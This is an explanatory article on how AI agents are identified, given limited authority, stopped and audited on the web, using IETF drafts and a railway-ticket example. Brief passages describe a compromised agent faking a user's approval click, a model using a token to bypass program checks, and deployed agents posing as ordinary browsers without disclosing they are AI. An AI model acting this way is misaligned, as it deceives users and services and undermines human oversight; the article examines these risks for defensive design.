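The example request does no more than the draft requires. Its signature covers only the host name and the key address, so until the signature expires, anyone who intercepts the request can copy the headers onto a different request to the railway, such as one to buy a ticket. An agent can prevent this by also signing the method and the path, and it can add a digest of the request's body. Meunier and Major don't require the digest because most automated requests only fetch pages, and calculating one would make agents hold back data they would otherwise stream.

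### What a valid signature leaves open

The railway now knows that someone with a key from agents.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the request is authorized. The signature also doesn't show which language model is running.

The signature also doesn't show who gave the order. The group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), excludes authenticating end users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions, and tracking bots' reputations. In an example in the draft, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page, and both sign the request. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act on the agent's behalf.

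The signature may not even identify an individual agent. Under the draft, each provider would sign its bots' requests with its own key, and the draft recommends separate keys for agents the provider wants to tell apart. A company could run thousands of agents under one address, whereas AIMS gives each agent its own identifier. An agent can also abandon its address and start again with another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

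Stolen keys are a more practical weakness, because the draft has no way to revoke them. A company can remove a stolen key from its directory, but each server keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft lets servers keep a copy for a day.

### Domains, owners and registries

By default, Web Bot Auth ties an agent's identity to a domain name. A standard reserves the key directory's location for the domain's operator, so the railway can treat "agents.example" as the agent's name and not just as the place where it found a key. Meunier and Major consider such a name necessary for only two of the eight uses they list, which are matching a crawler to a name in a site's robots.txt file and judging extra information that an agent sends about itself. Rate limits, blocking and logs need only a stable address. They also recommend that the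 directory sign its response with every key it lists, to prevent someone from republishing the list under another domain. These checks don't show that the domain's owner is trustworthy, and anyone can register a new domain cheaply.

A rival design, the Signature-Key header, offers agents more choice. An agent could use it to send a key without a name, point to a set of keys online, present a chain of certificates, or show that another party had delegated signing to it. Pauly asked the IETF's HTTP group to decide by 26 February 2026 whether to adopt a draft for the header. Meunier and Major leave the header to that separate draft.

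In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026) of Huawei propose a "dual-identity credential" that contains the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and the person or organisation responsible for it. In their example, an agent tries to join a company's internal network. If it can prove only its own identity, the network may treat it as a guest or turn it away. If the credential also names Alice in research and development as its owner, the network can give the agent access that suits her role.

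An identity server would issue these credentials through a local proxy, which also gathers evidence about the agent's condition. The owner has to sign the agent's application for credentials, and Ni and Liu describe three ways to arrange this, each with a different weakness. If the owner signs the application before it leaves the computer, perhaps with a hardware key, a compromised agent might persuade the owner to approve something malicious. If the owner runs a gateway that reviews every application, an attacker who takes over the gateway can approve any agent behind it. If the identity server contacts the owner separately, an attacker may intercept that channel and forge or replay the owner's answer.

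The draft defines an owner broadly enough to include a physical device or an automated policy engine, so an owner's signature doesn't necessarily mean that a person looked at the application. The signature also ties the agent to its owner only at the time of issue, and tracing that owner later is a separate problem. The draft remains an individual submission, and its security section contains only a placeholder.

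The W3C's standards allow a similar binding without a shared identity server. A decentralized identifier (DID) is a string such as "did:web:agents.example". The middle part names a method for finding a file that lists the identifier's public keys. With the "web" method, the file is on the domain's website, so the identifier depends on the domain name system much as Web Bot Auth does. With the "key" method, the identifier contains the public key, so no website is needed, but changing the key changes the identifier. Web Bot Auth has the same problem when a server can't connect a key to an address.

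A verifiable credential adds a signed claim from an issuer. A registry might check a company's papers and then issue a credential stating that the company controls "did:web:agents.example". The agent would present the credential and prove that it holds the key for that identifier. The railway would verify the registry's signature and check that the credential had not expired or been revoked. The W3C's Agent Identity Registry Protocol group has proposed a format of this kind, but the railway would still have to decide which registries to trust.

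### Anonymous Bot Authentication

A site that can identify every bot can also block the ones it dislikes. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives examples where that would harm the public. A government site might block bots that track police activity, a housing site might block bots that test for discrimination, and a shop might block bots that compare prices. Identifying every bot would also make it harder for people to read the web anonymously with automated tools.

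Their answer is to let a bot show that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. Suppose a price-comparison bot wants to read the railway's fares:

1. The bot registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets bots under a policy of its own. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100. If the bot qualifies, the anchor gives it a signed endorsement.
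2. On its first visit, the bot contacts a moderator, which the railway or a partner runs. It sends a zero-knowledge proof, data that convinces the moderator that the bot has a valid endorsement from that anchor without revealing the endorsement itself.
3. The proof includes a nullifier, a value tied to the moderator's domain and the current time window. If the bot uses the same endorsement again in that window, the value will be the same, so it can't collect a pile of credentials. Another site should see a different value and so be unable to match the visits.
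4. The moderator issues an anonymous credential with a usage limit. It can set different limits for different anchors but not for individual bots from the same anchor, because it can't tell them apart.
5. The bot presents the credential when it makes further requests. The site can block it when it exceeds the limit, but cannot link its visits through the credential.

A zero-knowledge proof of this general kind takes far more computing and bandwidth than the credential, so the bot makes one proof to cover many requests. The draft builds on MoLE, a set of proposed protocols that Meunier co-wrote. Rescorla and Barnes think MoLE's current nullifier leaves out the moderator's identity, which could prevent a bot from using one endorsement at several sites. They also warn that their own system has not had significant security analysis.

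When bots are anonymous, a site can limit how much each one does and refuse bots from anchors it distrusts, but it can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what one of them did. Rescorla and Barnes add that two bots can collude to exceed the limits if they visit different sites. If an anchor's checks are cheap and lax, one bot can also register many times. A dishonest site that serves as its own anchor might recognise each bot by giving it a different signing key.

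The site may still recognise the bot by other means, such as its IP address or the technical quirks of its browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) collected such fingerprints from AI tools sent to specially prepared websites. The anonymous design seems best suited to reading public pages, because a railway that sells Ana a ticket needs to know whose account to charge and which agent to ask about if something goes wrong.

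### Fast lanes and gatekeepers

The Web Bot Auth group ran into objections at its first meeting, held in Montreal in November 2025, twelve days after the IETF announced the group's formation. According to the IETF's minutes, the chairs dropped the planned presentations to revisit what problem the group was solving. Daniel Gillmor expected sites and bots to keep trying to outwit each other with or without signatures, in which case the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Gillmor also gave the hypothetical example of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, wanting to see the prices an anonymous shopper sees but having to use a bot that identifies itself first. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputations build up over time and could concentrate traffic among a few bots. Alissa Cooper thought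 identity was a poor proxy for behaviour.

Thibault Meunier replied that the aim was also to get bots fair access to the Internet. The design partly supports this. An operator needs only a domain and a key, which cost much less than a dedicated block of IP addresses, and doesn't have to make an agreement with each site. The current draft also states that a missing signature is neither evidence about the sender nor grounds for treating it differently. Sites can still do so, though, and a small operator with a new domain still has no reputation. The charter commits the group to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" but doesn't specify how.

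Bot filtering is already partly concentrated in one company, Cloudflare. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found a recognisable anti-bot service on 18.5% of the landing pages in its dataset, and 75.9% of the services it detected were Cloudflare's. If few pages use more than one service, Cloudflare filters bots on about one in seven of those pages. Zyte has a commercial interest in the subject, and its method misses filters that sites build themselves.

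Cloudflare employs Meunier and also runs a programme that approves "verified" bots, with faster approval promised to applicants whose signatures are well formed. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, the company also blocks crawlers that collect AI training data from new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise. A company in this position can make signatures close to compulsory for many bots, even though the standard makes them optional.

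Anonymous authentication would reduce the power of such a gatekeeper but not eliminate it. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, which serves pages for many sites, could act as its own anchor. It could then refuse to register a bot, but it could not easily single out a registered bot on behalf of one customer. They also prefer a small number of anchors, or at least of policies, so that bots don't constantly need new endorsements. Those few anchors would have considerable power over which bots get in.

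The group set aside 40 minutes for each design at its July 2026 meeting, according to the IETF's agenda. Six weeks later it had a working group document for signed requests, while the anonymous design was still an individual submission.

Few agents seemed to sign their requests at the start of 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Six of the others identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like human visitors. The index found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. These figures date from February and rely partly on what companies publish, so they may understate current use of signatures. Still, they suggest that a site receiving an unsigned request in 2026 can't assume a person sent it.

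## How is an agent given limited authority, and how is it withdrawn?

After the railway identifies the agent, it still has to find out what Ana has allowed the agent to do. With OAuth, the agent gets a token that covers only the actions she approved. If Ana gave the agent her railway password instead, it could do everything she can, including cancel her season pass, and she would have to change the password to stop it.

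OAuth has four roles. In this example, Ana is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. Her agent is the client, the program that requests access. The resource server is the service that holds what the client requests, such as Ana's calendar or her railway account. The authorization server checks who Ana is, prompts her to say what she will allow and issues the access token. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as an ordinary OAuth client, and as a resource server when another agent calls it.

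### How the agent gets its token

Suppose Ana wants a travel agent (still a piece of software) to find a free day in her calendar and buy a ticket to Lyon for no more than €120. To keep the first version simple, assume that the calendar and the railway both accept tokens from one authorization server, login.example. When a person grants the access, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorization code flow:

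1. The agent sends Ana's browser to login.example with a description of the access it wants.
2. Ana logs in there, preferably with a passkey, which a fake website can't trick her into revealing. She reads the request and approves it.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent's address with a short authorization code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to login.example and authenticates itself with its own credential.
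5. The server checks both and returns an access token.

The agent never handles Ana's password, and the token never passes through her browser. A thief who intercepts the code in step 3 can't redeem it without the agent's credential. Many systems add a check called PKCE, in which the agent generates a random secret, sends a hash of it in step 1 and sends the secret itself in step 4. The server can then confirm that the same program started and finished the flow.

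An agent that isn't acting for a particular person, such as one that checks stock levels every night, can request a token in its own name without going through a browser.

### One token, two names

The token might contain the following, with the server's signature left out:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "client_id": "spiffe://agents.example/travel/4821",
  "aud": ["https://calendar.example", "https://railway.example"],
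  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "calendar_access",
      "locations": ["https://calendar.example"],
      "actions": ["events.read"] },
    { "type": "ticket_purchase",
      "locations": ["https://railway.example"],
      "actions": ["tickets.buy"],
      "max_amount": { "amount": "120.00", "currency": "EUR" } }
  ]
}
```

The "iss" field names the server that issued the token. "sub" identifies Ana and "client_id" identifies the agent, so the railway can tell that the request comes from Ana's agent and not Ana herself. Under the AIMS draft, a service must consider both identities when it decides whether to allow a request. "aud", short for audience, lists the services that should accept the token. The last two numbers are the times of issue and expiry, five minutes apart.

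OAuth's original way to describe permissions is a list of words called scopes, such as "calendar.read". A scope has no convenient place for an amount of money. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds the "authorization_details" field, which lets a token carry structured limits.

The €120 limit applies to each purchase, not to total spending, so an agent can buy twelve tickets at €100 each without exceeding it. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) uses a similar field and defines no total budget, on the principle that every limit in the draft should have a named party to enforce it. If the agent shops at both a railway and a hotel, neither can see the total on its own. A separate experimental draft covers spending totals and the metering they need.

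Even the limit on a single purchase depends on the railway's software. McGuinness requires a service that follows the draft to refuse a request unless it can enforce all of the token's constraints. But a service that reads only the older scopes would let the agent buy a ticket at any price.

### Passing work to a second agent

The travel agent finds that Ana is free on 15 December and that fares are around €84. It then asks a second agent, run by fares.example, to find a discount and buy the ticket.

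The travel agent could forward its token to the fare agent. The fare agent could then read Ana's calendar, which it doesn't need to do, and spend €120 on a ticket. The railway's records would show the travel agent as the buyer, because that is the name in "client_id". Anyone who found the token in the fare agent's logs could also use it. Kasselman and colleagues call it an antipattern for a tool to forward the tokens it receives.

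OAuth's alternative is token exchange. The travel agent sends its token to login.example and asks for a new one that only the fare agent will accept, for purchases up to €90. The fare agent exchanges that token in turn for one that it can use at the railway:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "client_id": "spiffe://agents.example/travel/4821",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://fares.example/rail/17" },
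  "aud": "https://railway.example",
  "iat": 1796461260,
  "exp": 1796461380,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "ticket_purchase",
      "locations": ["https://railway.example"],
      "actions": ["tickets.buy"],
      "max_amount": { "amount": "90.00", "currency": "EUR" } }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
}
```

The first exchange removed the calendar permission and lowered the limit by €30. The second exchange changed the audience to the railway. This token lasts two minutes. Its "cnf" field contains a fingerprint of the fare agent's key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. McGuinness requires this protection for tokens passed to a second agent and recommends it for the first agent's own tokens.

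The example follows McGuinness's naming convention, in which "client_id" still identifies the agent Ana approved and "act" identifies the one now acting. A railway that ignores "act" will blame the travel agent for whatever the fare agent does. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) also narrows authority through token exchange, without adding any new fields or servers to OAuth.

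However, Justin Richer told the agentproto session in Vienna, according to the IETF's minutes, that passing on a limited task often expands rights within that limit. The fare agent, for example, might have access to trade discounts that the travel agent lacks. The authorization server then has to check Ana's permission and the fare agent's own rights together, which is harder than removing permissions from a list.

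### Inside one service, and between two

The railway probably uses separate programs to reserve seats, charge the card and issue tickets. If they pass the access token to one another, it ends up in more logs and crash reports. An attacker who finds it there could start a new purchase with different details.

When the request enters its systems, the railway can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which describes only this purchase. The issuer adds details such as the amount, the caller's network address and a unique transaction number. Kasselman and colleagues explain that nobody can use the token as an access token or for a different amount. If one of the railway's programs needs an outside service, it can exchange the transaction token for a new access token. The IETF's OAuth group was still drafting the specification for transaction tokens in July 2026.

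In practice, the railway probably has its own authorization server, which won't accept a token from login.example. For this case, the AIMS draft recommends identity and authorization chaining. The agent asks login.example to exchange its token for a signed grant addressed to the railway's authorization server. It then presents the grant to that server and receives a token that the railway accepts.

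This works only if the railway's server trusts login.example. A company can arrange such trust among the services its staff use, and a variant of the method saves employees from logging in to each one again. But Ana's travel agent may need to use a railway that nobody has set up in advance. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers access across domains, evidence of the user's consent, and delegation through several agents. Like Kasselman and colleagues' paper, it combines existing OAuth extensions.

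### Asking Ana again

Ana may not want the agent to make every purchase unsupervised. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that when a request seems risky, the authorization server either refuse it or get further approval from the user. The agent can request this approval through CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OpenID Foundation protocol. The agent contacts the authorization server, which sends a notification to Ana's phone. She approves or rejects the purchase there, and the agent sees none of her login details.

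Many agents already ask for confirmation in their own window, perhaps with a button that reads "Buy this ticket?". The AIMS draft forbids an agent to treat a click on that button as sufficient authorization. The agent has to turn the click into an approval that the authorization server records, because that server makes the final decision. A click is also unreliable evidence, since the agent's own software draws the button and reports the answer. A faulty or compromised agent could report a click that never happened, and the railway would have no way to check.

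For similar reasons, the draft forbids exposing credentials to the language model, including the access tokens described here and the agent's own keys. A model that held a token could leak it to an attacker, or use it directly and bypass any checks in the program around it.

CIBA doesn't fit longer tasks well. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the client has to start the process, but the need for approval may arise while a task is already running, several steps away from the agent Ana is using. They expect this to need more design work. Ana's approval is also only as reliable as the description on her phone, much of which may come from the agent.

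### What MCP requires

The tool protocol MCP has its own profile of OAuth. WorkOS (2026), a guide from a company that sells login software, describes the tool's server as the resource server and the agent or the application hosting it as the client. The current revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July, requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1. This consolidated version of OAuth was still a draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

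Much of the profile covers how an agent connects to a tool for the first time. The agent has to find out which authorization server issues tokens for the tool, so the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), already required the tool's server to publish that information. The authorization server then needs information about the agent. MCP's developers recommend a Client ID Metadata Document, in which the client_id is a web address where the developer publishes the agent's name and other details. The authorization server fetches the page, so nobody has to register the agent beforehand.

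An agent can use a web address as its client_id with every authorization server. This replaces dynamic client registration, in which an agent registered automatically with each server and received a different client_id from each. The Model Context Protocol documentation now lists dynamic client registration as deprecated.

Sage IT's *What OAuth Model Does MCP Use* adds that clients must use PKCE and that a tool's server must check that each token was issued for it. That check stops one tool from using Ana's token at another, as long as the second tool does it.

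An agent may discover partway through a long task that it needs another permission. MCP handles this through "step-up" authorization. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, explains that under the July revision, clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for more. This presumably stops a new token from breaking work already under way, but an agent that follows the advice over a long task will gather permissions and rarely give any up.

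Companies can also take authorization decisions away from individual users through Cross App Access, an addition described in Auth0's *MCP November 2025 Specification Update* (2026). An employer could then set the limits for every agent its staff use, and an employee might see no approval screen.

### Who turns a task into permissions?

Ana asked for a trip to Lyon, and the agent or the authorization server has to turn that request into permissions such as "events.read" and "tickets.buy". Kasselman and colleagues call the task a mission and expect a planning step to work out the permissions before the agent requests access, but they leave the method out of scope.

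McGuinness argues that, as a result, no single part of OAuth can detect when the agent has drifted to another task or Ana has called off the trip. Every token may still be valid and every request within its limits. Rich Authorization Requests don't solve the problem because, according to McGuinness's *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, they specify what the agent is allowed to do but not the task it is meant to carry out.

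McGuinness proposes that the authorization server keep a record of the mission. The agent submits a goal, a list of services and an expiry date, and may add constraints. The server derives a set of permissions and shows them to the person who must approve them. After approval, it stores the goal and the permissions, with a hash of each, so that an auditor can detect later changes. Every token carries the mission's identifier and the hash of the approved permissions, and the server issues tokens only while the mission is active.

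In McGuinness's example, an agent must reconcile a company's third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500. The server derives one permission to read invoices issued from July to September and another to write journal entries up to $500. This case is easy because the goal almost spells out the permissions. For less explicit goals, McGuinness prescribes no method, and two servers may derive different permissions from the same text. McGuinness prefers that the agent propose permissions and the server narrow them, and considers generating them from free text the least portable option. The agent may therefore still do much of the interpreting, as it does under the AIMS draft, but a person approves the result and every token refers back to it.

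*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol that is not built on OAuth. Hardt edited OAuth 2.0 and co-authored OAuth 2.1, but considers OAuth's foundations wrong for agents that contact services they have never registered with. In AAuth, Ana chooses a "person server" to represent her. The agent sends this server a mission in ordinary language, and nobody can change the text once the server approves it. The agent can add updates, which go into a log.

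One of Hardt's examples is a holiday in Japan for two, with a budget of "around $5k" and an instruction to propose an itinerary before booking. The agent asks for tools to search the web and book flights and hotels. The approved mission lists only searching and reading, so the agent would have to ask again before booking anything.

The person server checks each later access request against the mission and the log. It can ask Ana or leave the decision to an automated supervisor, which may itself be an AI. Hardt argues that a fixed policy language can't determine whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Earlier attempts to agree on a common vocabulary for permissions across unrelated services did not scale, in Hardt's view, because what counts as appropriate access depends too much on context.

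McGuinness and Hardt disagree mainly about when to interpret the task. McGuinness's server does it once, before approval, and any service can then enforce the resulting limits without knowing what the trip is for. But these limits don't show whether a permitted purchase serves the trip. McGuinness leaves that to a separate layer, described in *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, which checks consequential actions as they happen. Hardt's person server keeps interpreting the task as it changes. But it can judge only the requests it sees, and AAuth does not enforce the list of approved tools. The server also builds up a detailed record of what Ana's agents do for her.

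McGuinness once criticised AAuth for having no lasting record of a task's authority, but withdrew the objection in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* after Hardt added missions. Others disagree about whether OAuth needs replacing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by people behind the AIMS draft, argues that agents have an "assembly gap": the necessary standards already exist, and developers only need to combine them. Kathleen Moriarty said during the Vienna session that OAuth had been found not to fit. Ted Hardie wanted to keep tokens that link a request to a mission separate from tokens that authorize an action. This distinction matters for safety because a service that confused them could treat a mission label as permission to act.

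### Mandates for payments

A vocabulary is easier to agree on for payments, because shops and banks already share definitions of an amount, a currency and a merchant. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is developing standards for agent payments, drawing on Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kasselman and colleagues list AP2 among their references but set no rules for payments.

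AP2 uses signed statements called mandates. The first version, which Google published in September 2025, has two main ways to buy something. If Ana is present, the merchant signs the final basket and she signs her approval of it. If she will be away, she signs a statement of intent beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy when an offer meets them. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links proof of the customer's identity to a record of what the customer authorized and what the agent then did. It can limit what the merchant and the bank each see to the parts they need.

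An OAuth token is login.example's statement to the railway that Ana approved the purchase. A mandate can carry Ana's own signature, which her bank can check months later if she disputes the charge. The bank can also enforce a total budget more easily than the railway can, because it sees every charge to her card. Neither design makes a vague instruction precise. If Ana signs a request for "a convenient train under €120", the agent still decides what counts as convenient.

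### Taking authority back

Suppose Ana withdraws her approval at login.example while the agent is working. The server stops issuing tokens to the agent, but the agent may already have one that still works. The railway checks a token's signature and expiry time itself and doesn't normally ask login.example whether she has withdrawn her approval.

The usual remedy is to make access tokens expire quickly. The agent also receives a longer-lived refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ana again. A three-hour task needs 36 five-minute access tokens. The server can refuse each renewal, but the agent could still buy many tickets before its current token expires.

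The railway can shorten the delay by asking login.example whether a token is still active, which is called token introspection. That adds a message to every request, and the railway can't get an answer if login.example is offline.

A third option is for login.example to announce the change. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets organisations send one another security events, such as the end of a session, a suspected stolen token or a higher risk level. Under the AIMS draft, a service that receives such an event should reduce the agent's access, perhaps by deleting stored tokens or checking its policy again. It must not continue to rely on a permission it knows has been withdrawn. But the draft makes subscribing to these events optional, and a railway that doesn't subscribe won't receive them.

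Hardt specifies withdrawal in more detail. When the person server revokes a token that identifies to services the person an agent acts for, it contacts the service named in the token and any authorization server that received the token. Those servers then revoke any tokens they issued based on it. The person server should also follow the chain to any further agents. Each step can fail because a service is unreachable or doesn't support revocation. The token then works until it expires, up to an hour for most tokens and up to 24 hours for the one that identifies the agent. Hardt advises anyone who needs an immediate stop to issue shorter-lived tokens rather than rely on every revocation arriving.

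### Stopping halfway

Withdrawing a token prevents later requests but doesn't stop the agent's program or reverse a purchase. McGuinness says that revoking a mission doesn't undo completed actions. In AAuth, an agent must stop working on a mission once it learns that the mission has ended. However, the person server has no way to notify the agent, so the agent finds out only when it next contacts the server, which might not be for some time if it already has the tokens it needs.

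Pamela Dingle observed in Vienna that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. The travel agent may have handed the job to the fare agent and shut down. Ana's instruction to stop then has to reach a program she has never dealt with, possibly in another company's system. McGuinness's authorization server can't even count the tokens that a server in another domain issues under the same mission.

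Pausing an agent is harder still. Hardt leaves out a suspended state because the agent would have to keep asking, perhaps for hours, whether it could resume. Hardt prefers to end the mission and start another. McGuinness puts suspension in an optional companion draft and leaves to future work a way for agents to pause and resume with the tokens they hold. When the agentproto proponents suggested a session protocol that could pause and resume, Richard Barnes pointed out that no familiar Internet protocol, including those for the web and email, can do this.

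A sudden stop can also leave a task in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. If the agent has bought a ticket and reserved a hotel when Ana calls off the trip, it needs permission to cancel both, but revoking the whole mission removes that permission too. Ana would need to withdraw the agent's authority to buy but keep or grant its authority to cancel and claim refunds, and each service would need information about which steps had already happened. The proponents' Vienna example, cancelling the hotel but keeping the flight, also needs a selective stop. Neither OAuth nor the two mission drafts specify how to do this across several agents.

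## Can an agent's action be traced to someone responsible?

Revoking a token doesn't cancel a ticket the agent has already bought. Suppose the fare agent buys Ana a non-refundable ticket for 16 December, although the only free day in her calendar is the 15th. She wants her money back, but the company that runs her travel agent, the one that runs the fare agent, or the railway may have made the mistake.

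To settle this, someone needs a record of what happened, such as the time of the purchase and the contents of the request. Attribution connects that record to a particular agent. Liability concerns which person or company is legally responsible for the result. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. The railway's log may show that the purchase came from a cloud company's IP address, but not which agent made it. A signature may prove that the fare agent sent the request, while the contract between the two agent companies doesn't cover who pays for mistakes. The railway could also refund Ana without finding out which agent was wrong.

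### What the AIMS draft requires

Kasselman and colleagues require every deployment to keep durable audit logs of its authorization decisions and of any later changes to access. The logs must contain at least the following information, shown here for Ana's ticket:

| Required information | Example |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | spiffe://fares.example/rail/17 |
| User or system the agent acts for, if any | ana-7731 |
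| Resource or tool | The railway's ticket service |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Buy one ticket; allowed |
| Time and an identifier that links related events | 09:02:00 UTC, trace-abc |
| Posture assessment or risk level that influenced the decision | Approved software version |
| Any revocation or other remedial step, and its cause | None |

These entries would show that the railway allowed the fare agent to buy a ticket for Ana. They don't include her instruction, so they wouldn't show that she wanted to travel on the 15th. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of calls across services.

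The logs must also be tamper-evident, which means that someone who checks them can detect a later change. The AIMS draft prescribes no method. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual submission, proposes a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n−1))

Editing a record changes its hash and every hash after it. But an operator who controls the whole log can edit a record and recompute those hashes, and only someone outside the company who has kept a copy of a later hash would notice. Sharif's draft also allows signatures, but they are optional, and an operator who holds the signing key can re-sign the altered records.

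Each organisation decides for itself how long to keep the logs.

### Following one purchase

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, want the trail to begin with what the user asked for. They published a first design on 18 May 2026 and a revision in September. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give an example much like Ana's. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through agents run by a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Applied to Ana's ticket, their design would work roughly as follows:

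1. Ana's app stores her request as an interaction record. The task receives a trace identifier, such as "trace-abc", which every later record repeats.
2. Ana approves the access at login.example. An authorization transition record stores the old permissions, the new ones and the reason for the change. Any later narrowing, expiry or revocation adds another record, so an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any given moment.
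3. The travel agent reads her calendar. The calendar service writes an action record of the request as it arrived, which may differ from the agent's own account of it.
4. The travel agent hands the purchase to the fare agent. A delegation record names both agents, the permission passed on and its limits.
5. The fare agent buys the ticket, and the railway writes its own action record. The trace identifier has travelled with each request, in the access token or in HTTP headers.
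6. An auditing service puts the records into a common format, signs them and registers them with a public or shared log.
7. After Ana complains, an auditor collects every record marked "trace-abc" and compares the purchase with her request and with the permissions in force at the time.

The railway's record might look like this, though the field names are only placeholders:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
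  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "del-789",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T09:02:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent",
             "id": "spiffe://fares.example/rail/17" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana-7731" },
  "action": { "type": "api_call",
              "target": "railway.example",
              "operation": "buy_ticket" },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana-7731",
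                       "spiffe://agents.example/travel/4821",
                       "spiffe://fares.example/rail/17"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["tickets.buy"],
                     "expires_at": "2026-12-05T09:03:00Z" }
}
```

The "parent_id" points to the delegation record, which points back towards Ana's request. None of the sample records has a field for the travel date, so the auditor would also need the messages between the two agents, which the design stores as interaction records. If the travel agent asked for the 15th and the fare agent ordered the 16th, the fare agent made the mistake.

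The auditor doesn't have to trust either agent, because the railway and the calendar service keep their own records. That protection is weaker under an option Kühlewind and Birkholz added in September, in which each agent keeps its own store of records and sends copies to the agent it is dealing with. This needs no outside service, but the company that runs an agent also keeps the evidence about it. The May version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, had a separate work item on how agents ask people for approval and receive the answer. The September revision dropped that item and treats such exchanges as a possible subtype of interaction record.

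The design is meant to reconstruct events afterwards, and using the records to stop an agent in real time is out of scope. Kühlewind and Birkholz also list problems the design doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, operators who collude across all the roles, and the alignment of the model behind the agent.

### Attestation and transparency logs

A signed record may still come from tampered software. To detect this, the design uses RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), an architecture that the IETF published in 2023. The machine that produces a record also produces evidence about the software it is running. A separate verifier compares this evidence with known good values and issues a result, which the record includes or links to. If fares.example later blames an intruder who replaced its agent's code, the result could support or contradict that explanation.

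Someone might also delete a genuine record, or write a convenient one months later. To prevent this, the design uses SCITT, an IETF architecture for transparency logs that was first aimed at supply chains. The auditing service submits a signed statement to the log, which adds it to a list that can only grow and returns a receipt. After that, nobody can change the record or plausibly deny that it existed.

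Logs of this kind commonly use a Merkle tree. The log hashes every statement, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing in pairs until one root hash remains. The receipt needs only 20 other hashes to prove that one statement is among 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20). The auditor combines them with the statement's hash and checks that the result equals the root the log signed. Two auditors can also compare roots to check whether the log has shown them different histories.

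A statement with a receipt can still be false, and a log omits any event that nobody registered. Receipts and logs are both optional in the design. An auditor who worries that a log operator might be compromised can ask for records to go to several logs.

### Who owns the agent once its credentials expire?

Suppose Ana's dispute reaches a court in 2028. The records identify the agent as "spiffe://fares.example/rail/17", whose credentials expired long ago. The company may have sold the service or let the domain lapse, and a different business may now use the name. The records are intact, but they may not lead to anyone Ana can sue.

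At the agentproto session in Vienna, Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether the group's gap analysis would list lasting ownership as missing or assume that another group had covered it, and if so, which one. The IETF's draft minutes record no answer.

Since then, no group's charter has clearly included this problem. An AIMS identifier lasts only as long as the workload's identity, and the domain names in Web Bot Auth can change owners. Ni and Liu's credential comes closest to a solution, but it records only who the owner was on the day it was issued.

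An audit group would be a natural place to address this question, but the charter Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed for the AUDIT group does not mention ownership. It covers agent identity, delegation and authorization, and leaves auditing policies and compliance frameworks to others. In the mailing-list discussion *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati remarked that the proposed work seemed to overlap a good deal with WIMSE and OAuth. Kühlewind's request for a session listed only one entirely new component, the data model for the records. The IETF declined the request in July, and its page gives no reason.

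Even the drafts that mention responsibility tend to assign it to the user. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) defines the principal as the human, or other "ultimately-accountable entity", on whose behalf an agent acts. This gives every chain of delegation a clear starting point, but in the railway example the principal is Ana, who did nothing wrong.

A lasting link between an agent and the organisation responsible for it would probably need a record of the organisation's legal name, its contact address and the dates it was responsible, held by someone other than that organisation. The IETF could define a format for this record fairly easily. Finding a body to check company papers and update the record whenever a business is sold would be harder.

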